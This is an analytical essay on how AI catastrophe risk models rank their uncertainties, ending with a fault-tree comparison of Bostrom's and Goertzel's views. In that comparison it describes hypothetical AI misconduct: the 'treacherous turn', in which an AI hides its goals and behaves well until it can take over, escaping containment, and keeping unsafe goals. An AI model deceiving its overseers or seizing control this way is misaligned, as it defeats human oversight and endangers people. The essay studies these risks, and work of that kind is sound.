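# Whether rival AI risk models agree on which uncertainties matter most

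## Rival models of AI risk and how to rank their uncertainties

An AI risk model is any explicit method for calculating the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, or of an event that would lead to one. Some models are systems of equations, while others are a few conditional probabilities that one forecaster estimated and multiplied together. Published estimates of the danger range from less than 0.1% to near certainty, but many of them depend on the same few open questions, such as how hard it is to make a powerful AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. People who disagree about the size of the danger might therefore agree about which question most needs an answer.

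Such agreement would be useful to anyone who has to act before the argument is settled. Suppose a funder can pay one team to answer one question, and will later spend a larger sum on protection based on the findings. One adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.25%, another at 25%. The funder has no good way to tell who is right. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the result, about 13%, is roughly half the second adviser's number. But if both advisers independently rank the same question first, the funder can pay for that research without resolving their disagreement about the total risk.

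Much of the spread in published numbers comes from people answering different questions, so we should check how far the advisers really disagree before comparing their lists.

### What the published estimates refer to

Estimates of this kind are nicknamed p(doom), but people define "doom" differently. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported that a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of reckless development. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists three researchers' estimates and the conditions attached to them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks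 containment* (2026) repeats an estimate that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the year before.

The other sources are surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a standing panel of AI experts answered in May and June 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about extinction.

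| Whose estimate | Chance | Of what outcome | By when, and on what condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, median | 0.08% | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030, if AI progress is slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Kauk |
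| Expert panel, median | 10% | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | Klainerman |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | No date | Klainerman |
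| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined | No date | Scribner |

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, belongs near the top of this table, but he gives no number and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The largest figure is more than a thousand times the smallest, but the two are estimates of very different things. One is the chance of mass death in the next few years if AI remains only an assistant to human workers. The other has no deadline or stated outcome. Even within the expert panel, estimates depended heavily on how catastrophe was defined. The median panelist gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For the death of a tenth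 of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, which is lower by a factor of 12 to 62. Estimates also depend on the date. With slow progress, the estimated chance of mass death rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher probabilities than the panel's 0.08%, but the definitions differ, so a person could hold both views without contradiction. Over several rounds, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome between 2025 and 2030. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

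Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement. The 1,321 researchers all read the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, although the question had no deadline, so some may have been thinking of this century and others of all time. A 2022 tournament, which Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute, specified both the outcome and the date. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on past questions, put the chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, while domain experts put it at 12%. When organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed, the two groups gave estimates of 0.12% and 20% for the same definition of existential catastrophe and the same deadline. A funder could therefore find a hundredfold gap between advisers' estimates, at least if it sought out advisers with opposing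 views.

Agreement among advisers may also be weak evidence, because they may be repeating the same published estimates. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models, and their answers clustered tightly around a median of 10%, with nine tenths between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published polls, which human advisers read too. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is making a wild guess.

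### Three open questions and where they enter a model

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a capable AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Timelines are the dates by which AI reaches stated levels of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. An extreme form of fast takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress sustains its own acceleration while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed.

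Timelines, alignment difficulty and takeoff speed all affect the danger, but where they enter depends on the model. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the danger into six premises, assigns each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies them. Timelines affect the first premise, that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the world strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Alignment difficulty affects the third, that it is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Takeoff speed has no premise of its own. Carlsmith considers it when discussing whether people could still correct the problem, so it affects the probability that some power-seeking grows into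 the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The product was about 5% in 2021, and Carlsmith raised it above 10% a year later.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models only the takeoff, from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Every month carries some danger of catastrophe, which rises with the capability of the systems and the pace at which developers train stronger ones, and falls as safety researchers learn more. The model therefore represents alignment difficulty with several numbers, chiefly how dangerous each level of capability is and how much a month of safety research reduces that danger.

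Takeoff speed matters in Gan's model because it determines how much researchers can learn before the most dangerous months. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to learn but adds months of exposure, so it would be more dangerous if nobody learned anything in the extra time. Gan borrowed the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed as a scenario input and does not present it as an estimate.

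The expert panel, which used no equations, accounted for the pace of progress by giving one probability conditional on slow progress to 2030 and another conditional on rapid progress. Its forecasts put the risk by 2050 five times as high under rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

Interviews offer a hint that researchers can agree on where to look while disagreeing about what they would find, as the funder hopes. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen, and those in universities doubted explosive growth more than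 those at the leading companies. This is only a hint because calling a risk urgent is not the same as ranking the questions one would most like answered.

### Three meanings of "matters most"

An adviser who says that a question matters most could mean that its answer moves the model's output more than any other input does. Or the adviser could mean that the answer would change what the funder does. Or that it explains why the two advisers disagree. These can be three separate questions, as in this case:

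Each adviser puts the chance that alignment fails at anywhere from 10% to 90%, then multiplies it by the chance that nobody stops the failed system in time, which one puts at 0.5% and the other at 50%. Both are sure that powerful AI will arrive well before 2100, in either 3 years or 20. The funder will buy the same safety programme whatever the risk turns out to be, and is deciding only whether to buy it now or save for a bigger one.

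Alignment difficulty changes each adviser's total the most, because it could be nine times higher at one end of its range than at the other. The arrival date doesn't change either total, but it is the only thing that affects the funder's choice. The advisers' totals differ by a factor of a hundred entirely because they disagree about whether somebody would stop a failing system in time.

Real disputes seem to have a structure like this last part. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the arguments of guests on a long-running interview podcast into premises, then looks for claims on which opposing guests contradict each other. It separates root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. LeCun and Yampolskiy, at opposite ends of the range of estimates, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree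 about what AI can do today. They disagree about issues such as how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the podcast's debate on extinction, forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect accounted for most of the disagreement. The method captures only what guests argue in public, which may not be what drives their private estimates.

### Measuring importance and comparing lists

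Sensitivity analysis addresses the first meaning by measuring how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The simplest version changes one input at a time. A more careful version varies all the inputs over their plausible ranges and divides up the resulting spread in the output, measured as variance. The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of that variance that learning the input exactly would remove on average. In the funder's example, alignment difficulty has an index of 1 for both advisers, and every other input has an index of 0. Real models are more complicated, and when their inputs multiply one another, some of the variance comes from combinations of inputs, which first-order indices leave out.

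The funder cares about the decision value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning an answer instead of before. This value is zero if no answer would change the choice. By that standard, research on alignment difficulty has no value to the funder in the example.

Belief value of information measures how much learning an answer is expected to change someone's probability, without considering any choice they face. It is related to the idea of a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. Belief value depends on the person, so it can miss the question behind a disagreement. Each adviser in the example is confident about whether people would stop a failing system and expects research to confirm their own figure. Neither would therefore rank that question high, although it accounts for the whole gap between them. The funder, who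 gives both advisers equal credence, would learn more from that question than from any other on the list.

Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are on a scale from -1 to 1, where 1 means identical order, -1 means reversed order, and 0 means that knowing one order doesn't help you predict the other. It covers the whole list, whereas a funder usually cares about the top. If two rankings of a hundred questions match exactly, except that places 1 to 10 in one are places 11 to 20 in the other and vice versa, their rank correlation is about 0.99, but they have no top-ten question in common. Top-ten overlap, the number of items that two rankings share among their first ten, would be zero in this case. It is less useful for short lists, because any two rankings of the same twelve questions share at least eight of their top ten.

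The Sobol index, like sensitivity analysis in general, takes the form of the model as given and deals with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers, such as whether the third of Carlsmith's premises deserves 40% or 80%. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps the model has and how they combine. A model that multiplies six premises once has a different structure from one in which danger builds up month by month while researchers learn, and adjusting Carlsmith's six probabilities can't turn the first into the second. A ranking can only include what its model includes. Takeoff speed would be missing from a list of Carlsmith's six inputs, and the date on which powerful AI arrives would be missing from a list of Gan's, because Gan's model starts at that date. These omissions don't mean that either author considers the missing question unimportant, though a funder who simply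 compared the two lists could easily think so.

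## When a ranking can survive a thousandfold difference in probability

Suppose two forecasters break the danger into the same steps, but one arrives at a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other at 0.01%. They can still agree on which question matters most. If the steps are independent and their probabilities multiply, the overall level of risk doesn't affect the ranking.

### Why the level cancels

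Write the risk as a product of factors, each of them a probability that the forecaster is unsure about. Each factor has a mean and a standard deviation, which is roughly how far the true value tends to be from the mean. Independence means that learning one factor reveals nothing about the others. A forecaster who learns the true value of one factor therefore keeps the others at their means, and the new estimate is the old one multiplied by (true value ÷ mean) for that factor. The typical size of the change is:

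change from learning factor i = mean risk × (standard deviation of factor i ÷ mean of factor i)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the coefficient of variation, or relative spread. The mean risk is the same for every factor, so it doesn't affect how the forecaster ranks them. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), in *Higher order Sobol' indices*, derive this for any model that multiplies its inputs, and conclude that coefficients of variation "govern importance". The first-order Sobol index doesn't depend on the level of risk either. A factor with relative spread c has an index of c² / (P − 1), where P is the product of (1 + c²) over all the factors and so is the same for each of them.

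In this example, each forecaster considers two values equally likely for each factor, and the low forecaster's values are a tenth of the high forecaster's:

| Factor | High forecaster | Low forecaster | Relative spread | Change in a 10% risk (points) | Change in a 0.01% risk (points) | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 20% or 80% | 2% or 8% | 0.6 | 6 | 0.006 | 72% |
| Developers deploy the system anyway | 28% or 52% | 2.8% or 5.2% | 0.3 | 3 | 0.003 | 18% |
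| Nobody stops it in time | 45% or 55% | 4.5% or 5.5% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 2% |

The indices are identical for the two forecasters. Together they account for about 92% of the variance, and the rest comes from combinations of factors.

A thousandfold gap can come from smaller disagreements over several steps. Someone who gives 95% to each of six steps gets a total of 74%, while someone who gives 30% to each gets 0.07%. But a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how unsure the first person can be. A factor with a mean of 95% can have a relative spread of at most 0.23, while one with a mean of 30% can have a relative spread of up to 1.5. Equal relative spreads are therefore easiest to believe when the gap comes from a factor that both people consider settled. This was true of the funder's two advisers, who gave different chances that nobody would stop a failed system but were each sure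 of their own estimate.

The formula also assumes that research reveals the right probability for a step. If a forecaster instead finds out whether the step happens, the step's factor will be 0 or 1. Its relative spread is then the square root of (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the step's probability. This spread grows as p falls, from 1 at a 50% chance to 3 at a 10% chance, so the least likely step always ranks first. Owen and colleagues similarly find that when a function is zero unless every input falls inside a small window, the input with the narrowest window is the most important. Two forecasters who plan to wait until they know whether each step happens will have the same ranking only if they agree on the order of the steps from least to most likely.

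They also need to use the same measure. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measure the belief value of a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. They warn that different measures of information can rank the same questions differently. Suppose one question has a 1% chance of multiplying the estimated risk by 10, and otherwise lowers it by about 9%. A second question is equally likely to multiply the estimate by 0.2 or by 1.8. The first has the larger relative standard deviation, 0.90 against 0.80, so it ranks higher by variance. But if the risk is small, the second is expected to reduce entropy by about two and a half times as much.

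### Forecasters who doubt different things

The ranking can reverse even when the estimated risk stays the same. Suppose the low forecaster is fairly sure about alignment, with a 4.5% or 5.5% chance of failure, but unsure whether anybody would stop a failed system, with a 2% or 8% chance that nobody does. The total risk is still 0.01%. But learning about alignment now moves it by 0.001 percentage points, while learning about the response moves it by 0.006, so this forecaster ranks the uncertainties in the opposite order from the high forecaster.

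A single published number, such as a 10% chance of extinction, therefore isn't enough to work out what its author would most like to know. Surveys don't solve this, because they measure how much people's estimates differ. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed widely, but each might have been quite sure of their own figure. Someone would have to ask each of them how unsure they are about each step.

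Analysts often fill this gap by choosing the ranges themselves. If an analyst varies every input by 10% in each direction, all the factors in a product have the same relative spread and tie for first place. In a more complicated model the factors wouldn't tie, but their order would depend only on the form of the model. Two analysts who did this could produce matching lists that don't reflect what either of them doubts. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a better practice for public health models. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution based on the available evidence and judgement, though for AI risk the distributions would have to rest mostly on judgement.

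### Needing both events, or either one

Suppose the chance X that a powerful AI system tries to seize control is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10, and the chance Y that the security around it fails is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. One modeller believes that a catastrophe requires both events, because a system that tries to escape still needs a way out. Another believes that either event is enough, because a system that tries to escape will get past any security, and if security fails, criminals will steal the system and misuse it.

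| Structure | Mean risk | Change from learning X | Change from learning Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Either is enough | 0.718 | 0.012 | 0.188 |

The modellers agree on every input and on how uncertain each one is, but one ranks X first and the other ranks Y first. If catastrophe requires both events, the risk is X times Y, so X ranks first because it has the larger relative spread (0.67 against 0.29). If either event is enough, the chance of escaping catastrophe is (1 − X) times (1 − Y), so the ranking depends on each input's spread relative to the chance that its event doesn't happen. This ratio is 0.04 for X and 0.67 for Y, so Y ranks first.

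Changing the level of one input doesn't affect the ranking in the first structure, but it can in the second. Suppose both modellers learn that they overestimated Y a hundredfold, and it is really 0.005 or 0.009. If a catastrophe needs both events, its probability falls a hundredfold and X still ranks ahead of Y by the same ratio. If either event is enough, X overtakes Y, because security failures are now too rare to contribute much. When all the routes to catastrophe are unlikely, their probabilities roughly add up, so a route's importance depends on how uncertain its probability is in percentage points.

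Engineers draw these structures as fault trees, diagrams that combine events through "and" and "or" steps. Running the same tree with numbers from two people, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, removes differences in structure, but the spreads of their numbers may still differ.

### Decisions with a threshold

When a decision is yes or no, decision value depends on how close the estimate is to the threshold for changing it. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a model of traffic pollution, in which a government adopts a policy only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The estimate is 375, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800, so research could change the decision from no to yes. If the threshold were 5,000, almost no finding could change the decision, even though the estimate would be just as uncertain.

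Suppose a safety programme costs $10 million, its benefit is proportional to the risk, and it is worth funding if the risk is above 1%. The current estimate is 2%. Learning how hard alignment is would multiply that estimate by either 0.6 or 1.4, with equal probability. Learning whether governments would shut down a failing system has a 10% chance of multiplying the estimate by 0.4 and a 90% chance of multiplying it by 1.067.

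The alignment answer has twice the spread of the shutdown answer, and four times its Sobol index. But it leaves the risk at 1.2% or 2.8%, so the funder pays for the programme in either case and gains nothing from the research. The shutdown answer might lower the risk to 0.8%. The funder would then save $10 million and forgo $8 million of benefit, a gain of $2 million. With a 10% chance of this happening, the answer is worth $200,000. Both values change if the starting risk is different:

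| Current risk | Choice without research | Value of alignment answer | Value of shutdown answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fund | $0 | $0 |
| 2% | Fund | $0 | $200,000 |
| 1% | Indifferent | $2,000,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.8% | Don't fund | $600,000 | $0 |
| 0.02% | Don't fund | $0 | $0 |

At least one answer has some value when the current risk is between about 0.7% and 2.5%. Two advisers whose estimates differ a thousandfold can't both be in that range, so for this decision at least one of them values every answer at zero and can't rank them. The values are highest at 1%, where the funder is indifferent between the options. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves that, quite generally, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent, and less the more strongly they prefer one option. Higher risk can therefore make research more or less valuable. This is consistent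 with *The Determinants of Information Value* (Hilton, 1981), which found that features of the decision setting have no consistent directional effect on the value of information.

Engineers have seen the same thing in real projects. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) examined a proposed basin to hold floodwater from the Danube. They expected its benefits to exceed its costs by about €6.8 million. The size of indirect flood damage had a Sobol index of 0.34, and learning it was worth up to €215,000. The height of the dikes had an index of 0.05, but learning it was worth only about €200. The team then lowered the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, from 2% to 1%. The Sobol indices didn't change, but the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the value of learning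 any input fell to practically zero, because the basin was now clearly worth building.

In the same work, Straub and colleagues compared three Swiss sites for burying nuclear waste by the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large Sobol index at every site. But the same site was safest whatever the rate, so learning the rate had no decision value, and neither did learning any other input in the model.

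Analysts can also focus on the wrong inputs when they check only how close each one is to the threshold where the decision changes. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, reanalysed a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The original analysis had picked out five inputs as important because plausible values came close to making another treatment better. None of the five was worth more than 1.2% of the 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life expected from the best treatment. The most valuable single input, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, was not among the five. In an earlier article, *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) explain that a change of decision often brings only a small gain, so its likelihood alone overstates how much an input matters.

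### Decisions where the level still cancels

Some decisions are about how much to spend rather than whether to act. A funder might spend more on protection as the risk rises, and lose in proportion to the square of the gap between what it spends and what it should have spent. For losses of this kind, Straub and colleagues show that an input's decision value, as a share of the value of learning everything, equals its first-order Sobol index. The product result then applies to the decision as well as to the estimate. Real losses are unlikely to follow a square exactly, but the ranking may still hold. In Straub and colleagues' example of choosing the strength of a flood defence, the losses didn't follow a square, yet decision value and the Sobol index still ranked the three inputs in the same order.

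The level of risk also cancels if the funder has already decided how much to spend and only has to choose what to buy. Suppose one programme would cut the risk by 20% or 30%, another would cut it by 10% or 50%, and all these values are equally likely. Without research, the funder buys the second programme, which cuts the risk by 30% on average. Research on that programme is valuable because, if it shows a cut of only 10%, the funder can switch to the first and get 25% on average. This raises the expected reduction from 30% to 37.5%. Research on the first programme has no value, since even at its best that programme would only match the second's 30% average. Research on the second programme therefore ranks higher whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%, although it prevents a thousand times as much expected harm in the first case. The level still matters to a funder who is unsure whether to spend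 anything on AI safety, because that decision depends on whether the risk passes a threshold.

### Correlated inputs

Factors in a model of AI risk are unlikely to be independent. A developer in a hurry may neglect both alignment and security, for example. If X and Y are both high or both low nine times out of ten in the earlier structure, where a catastrophe needs both, learning X moves the estimate by 0.038 instead of 0.028. Learning Y moves it by 0.034, nearly three times as much as before, mainly because X is probably high when Y is. X still ranks first, but narrowly. Two models with identical means and spreads could therefore differ on whether Y is worth studying because only one of them includes the correlation.

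Sobol indices are harder to interpret in this situation. X has an index of 95% and Y has 79%, which add up to more than 100% because the two shares overlap. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that an index can then no longer be read as the percentage of variance that an input explains. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) studies an alternative, the Shapley effect, which divides the overlap between the inputs. It averages how much an input adds to the explained variance over every order in which someone could learn the inputs. Here, the Shapley effects are 58% for X and 42% for Y.

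Which measure is better depends on how many answers the funder can pay for. A funder who can pay for only one wants to know how much it would reveal, including what it implies about everything else. Decision value already includes those implications. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) defines it for correlated inputs by updating all the other inputs on the answer before choosing the best option. If the funder can pay for several answers, they have to be valued together, because a group can be worth more or less than the sum of its members' separate values. Jackson and colleagues, for example, treat four numbers describing how stroke risk rises with pollution as a single item, since any study of one would inform them all.

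### Missing and divided inputs

Leaving an input out of a model amounts to assuming that it is known or irrelevant. In a product of independent factors, the omission doesn't change the ranking of the remaining inputs, because their relative spreads stay the same, but the missing input could have ranked first. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* points out that even the value of learning every input in a model covers only the uncertainty its builders included.

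Missing inputs can make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose one list ranks takeoff speed first, followed by five other questions, and another ranks the same five in the same order but omits takeoff speed. The rank correlation over the shared questions is a perfect 1, although the lists have different questions at the top. It would be more accurate to leave takeoff speed blank on the second list than to rank it last.

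A model can also rank a question low because it divides the question into pieces. Suppose alignment difficulty has a relative spread of 0.6 and the speed of government response has one of 0.4, so alignment difficulty ranks first. Another modeller with the same doubts represents alignment difficulty as three equally uncertain factors that multiply. Each factor has a relative spread of about 0.33, so government response now ranks first. Gan's model, which spreads alignment difficulty over several numbers, could rank it lower than a simpler model would for this reason. Recombining the pieces before comparing lists corrects the problem.

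### What to check when two rankings match

- Do both lists use the same measure, and does "learning" mean finding the right probability or finding out what happens?
- Do the spreads come from each forecaster's own doubts, from disagreement between people, or from a range that an analyst chose?
- Does a catastrophe need all of the steps, any one of them, or some mixture?
- What decision would the answer inform, and how close is each estimate to the point where the decision changes?
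- Which inputs tend to be high or low together, and do both models include this?
- Which inputs does one model leave out, or divide into several?

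## One fault tree with Bostrom's and Goertzel's numbers

Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel both think that machines far more intelligent than people are possible, but they disagree about how dangerous such machines would be. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) ran one fault tree with two sets of numbers, one meant to represent each man's views. This was an early attempt at a kind of work that is still uncommon. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to pay less attention to building risk models.

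### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The tree comes from ASI-PATH, a model that Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built without any numbers. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The model covers one route to disaster, in which people build a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is superintelligent, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold:

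1. Superintelligence of this kind is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains the power to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nobody, including another AI, deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The risk is the product of the six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and sixth to 1 because the dispute they were modelling wasn't about those. They gave no other justification, and thought the second should be much lower. A lower number that Bostrom and Goertzel both accepted wouldn't change the ranking, but a disagreement about one of these three could have ranked first. They probably didn't disagree much about the first two. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, agrees that superintelligence is very likely possible.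 He expects human-level AI a couple of decades earlier than the experts Bostrom cites, and calls this a minor difference.

### Three disagreements

Baum and colleagues put the chance that containment fails at 0.6 for Bostrom and 0.5 for Goertzel. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI of middling intelligence might realise that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew its real goals, and so behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks such an AI would give itself away, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated to maintain. He thinks it would probably behave badly before it had learned which behaviour people object to and how to hide it. Baum and colleagues kept the numbers close because spotting a bad AI early is only one part of containing it. Bostrom and Goertzel may also disagree about the other parts, such as how fast the AI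 improves, but the numbers don't cover that.

**Goals that people give the AI.** Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with anything like human values. Goertzel replies that AI can learn complicated things. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that a system with little computing power to spare would find it easier to adopt its teachers' values than to fake them, much as people who live in a foreign culture often come to adopt it sincerely. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he developed this into a "value learning thesis", which applies only to an AI that people teach interactively as its intelligence grows. The chance of failure is 0.9 for Bostrom and 0.4 for Goertzel.

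**Goals that the AI gives itself.** An AI with bad goals might still replace them with better ones. Bostrom thinks this unlikely, because an AI is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. He also wouldn't expect intelligence alone to improve its goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Goertzel suspects that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on a universal set of values, centred on joy, growth and choice. He adds that such abstract values could include much that people today would find abhorrent. The chance that the AI fails to make its goals safe is 0.95 for Bostrom and 0.5 for Goertzel.

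Multiplying the three factors gives a risk of 0.51 for Bostrom and 0.10 for Goertzel.

### Which disagreement matters most

Baum and colleagues left sensitivity analysis for later work, but their numbers are enough for a simple version. Give each man the other's number for one factor at a time, and see how far his total moves:

| Factor | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio | Fall in Bostrom's 0.51 | Rise in Goertzel's 0.10 |
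|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The factors rank in the same order whether we start from Bostrom's numbers or Goertzel's, but we can't infer from this whether the two agree. The total is a product, so replacing one person's number for a factor with the other's multiplies or divides the total by the ratio in the table. The factor with the largest ratio therefore comes first from either starting point. Any two people's numbers would give matching lists, as long as the same person had the higher number for every factor.

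The table shows which disagreements account for most of the gap, but not which question either man would most like answered. Only the paper's authors stated their doubts, by saying how much credence they gave each position. They gave Bostrom's position 10% on containment, 30% on the goals people give the AI and 90% on the goals it gives itself, with the rest going to Goertzel's, which produced a total of 25%. Finding out who was right about the goals people give the AI would typically move that total by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the AI's own goals and 1.5 for containment.

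The order is the same again, but this time it could have been different. For example, someone who was 95% sure of Goertzel's position on the goals people give the AI, and evenly split on the other two factors, would rank the AI's own goals first.

Small changes to the numbers could also reorder the table. The factor for the AI's own goals would come first if Goertzel's figure were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and last if it were 0.85. There is some reason to think the figure should be higher than 0.5. Goertzel mentioned universal values only in passing in the IEET essay, and said his main argument didn't depend on them. In a more recent interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AI with nasty values would probably become compassionate.

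Containment would move from last place to first if Goertzel's number were 0.25. Its low rank therefore depends heavily on the paper counting only the disagreement about spotting a bad AI.

Baum and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the numbers with little effort, for illustration, and that many could be wrong, some by orders of magnitude. The totals are not Bostrom's or Goertzel's own estimates. According to Goertzel, Bostrom's book never says that doom is probable. Goertzel commented on a draft of the 2017 paper, but when Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he said there was no rational way to estimate it and jokingly offered "π percent". Yampolskiy, who co-authored the 25% estimate, now puts the probability of doom at 99.99%.

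The gap is also only fivefold, so the paper provides no example of two people who disagree a thousandfold and accept the same tree.

### The same ranking and opposite advice

Confinement means cutting an AI off from the outside world, for example by disconnecting it from the internet and putting it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. This should make containment less likely to fail. But Baum and colleagues point out that it could also make the AI's goals worse, because an AI with less human contact has fewer chances to learn human values.

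Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about how openly AI should be developed. Bostrom suggested that superintelligence might have to come from a single international project, whose scientists would live in isolation and communicate with the world through one vetted channel. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, prefer open development, in which an AI could learn ethics from many people at once, perhaps by playing characters in online worlds.

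Baum and colleagues didn't estimate how confinement would change either factor, but hypothetical numbers show how the split could arise. Suppose strict confinement reduces by a third the chance that containment fails, but isolates the AI so much that people have a 95% chance of failing to give it safe goals. With Bostrom's numbers, the risk falls from 0.51 to 0.36. With Goertzel's, it rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Isolation makes little difference to Bostrom's chance of giving the AI safe goals, since he already expects that to fail, but it cuts Goertzel's from 60% to 5%.

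In this example, research on the goals people give an AI could lead Bostrom and Goertzel to agree about confinement. If Bostrom accepted Goertzel's 0.4 for that factor, confinement would increase his estimate of the risk too, from 0.23 to 0.36. Research on the goals an AI gives itself wouldn't help decide whether to confine it, although that factor ranks second in the table. The factor multiplies the risk by the same amount with or without confinement, so it can't affect which option is safer.

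The case for confinement also depends on how much isolation would interfere with teaching the AI, which the ranking doesn't include. Baum and colleagues suggest that developers might give the confined AI a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections. If that worked as well as human contact, confinement would cut both Bostrom's and Goertzel's totals by a third, and both should favour it.

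Their dispute is broader than this trade-off. Goertzel objects to letting a small elite control the technology, and doubts that governments could enforce such a restriction. He argues that AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need specialised materials and have no obvious commercial use. Goertzel and Pitt add that a member of a secret project could defect, or outsiders could seize the project by force. They admit that terrorists could copy an open project, and say that nobody can rigorously weigh these dangers against each other. The tree has no branch for people who misuse an AI, so it leaves out much of the dispute.

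### What the shared tree hides

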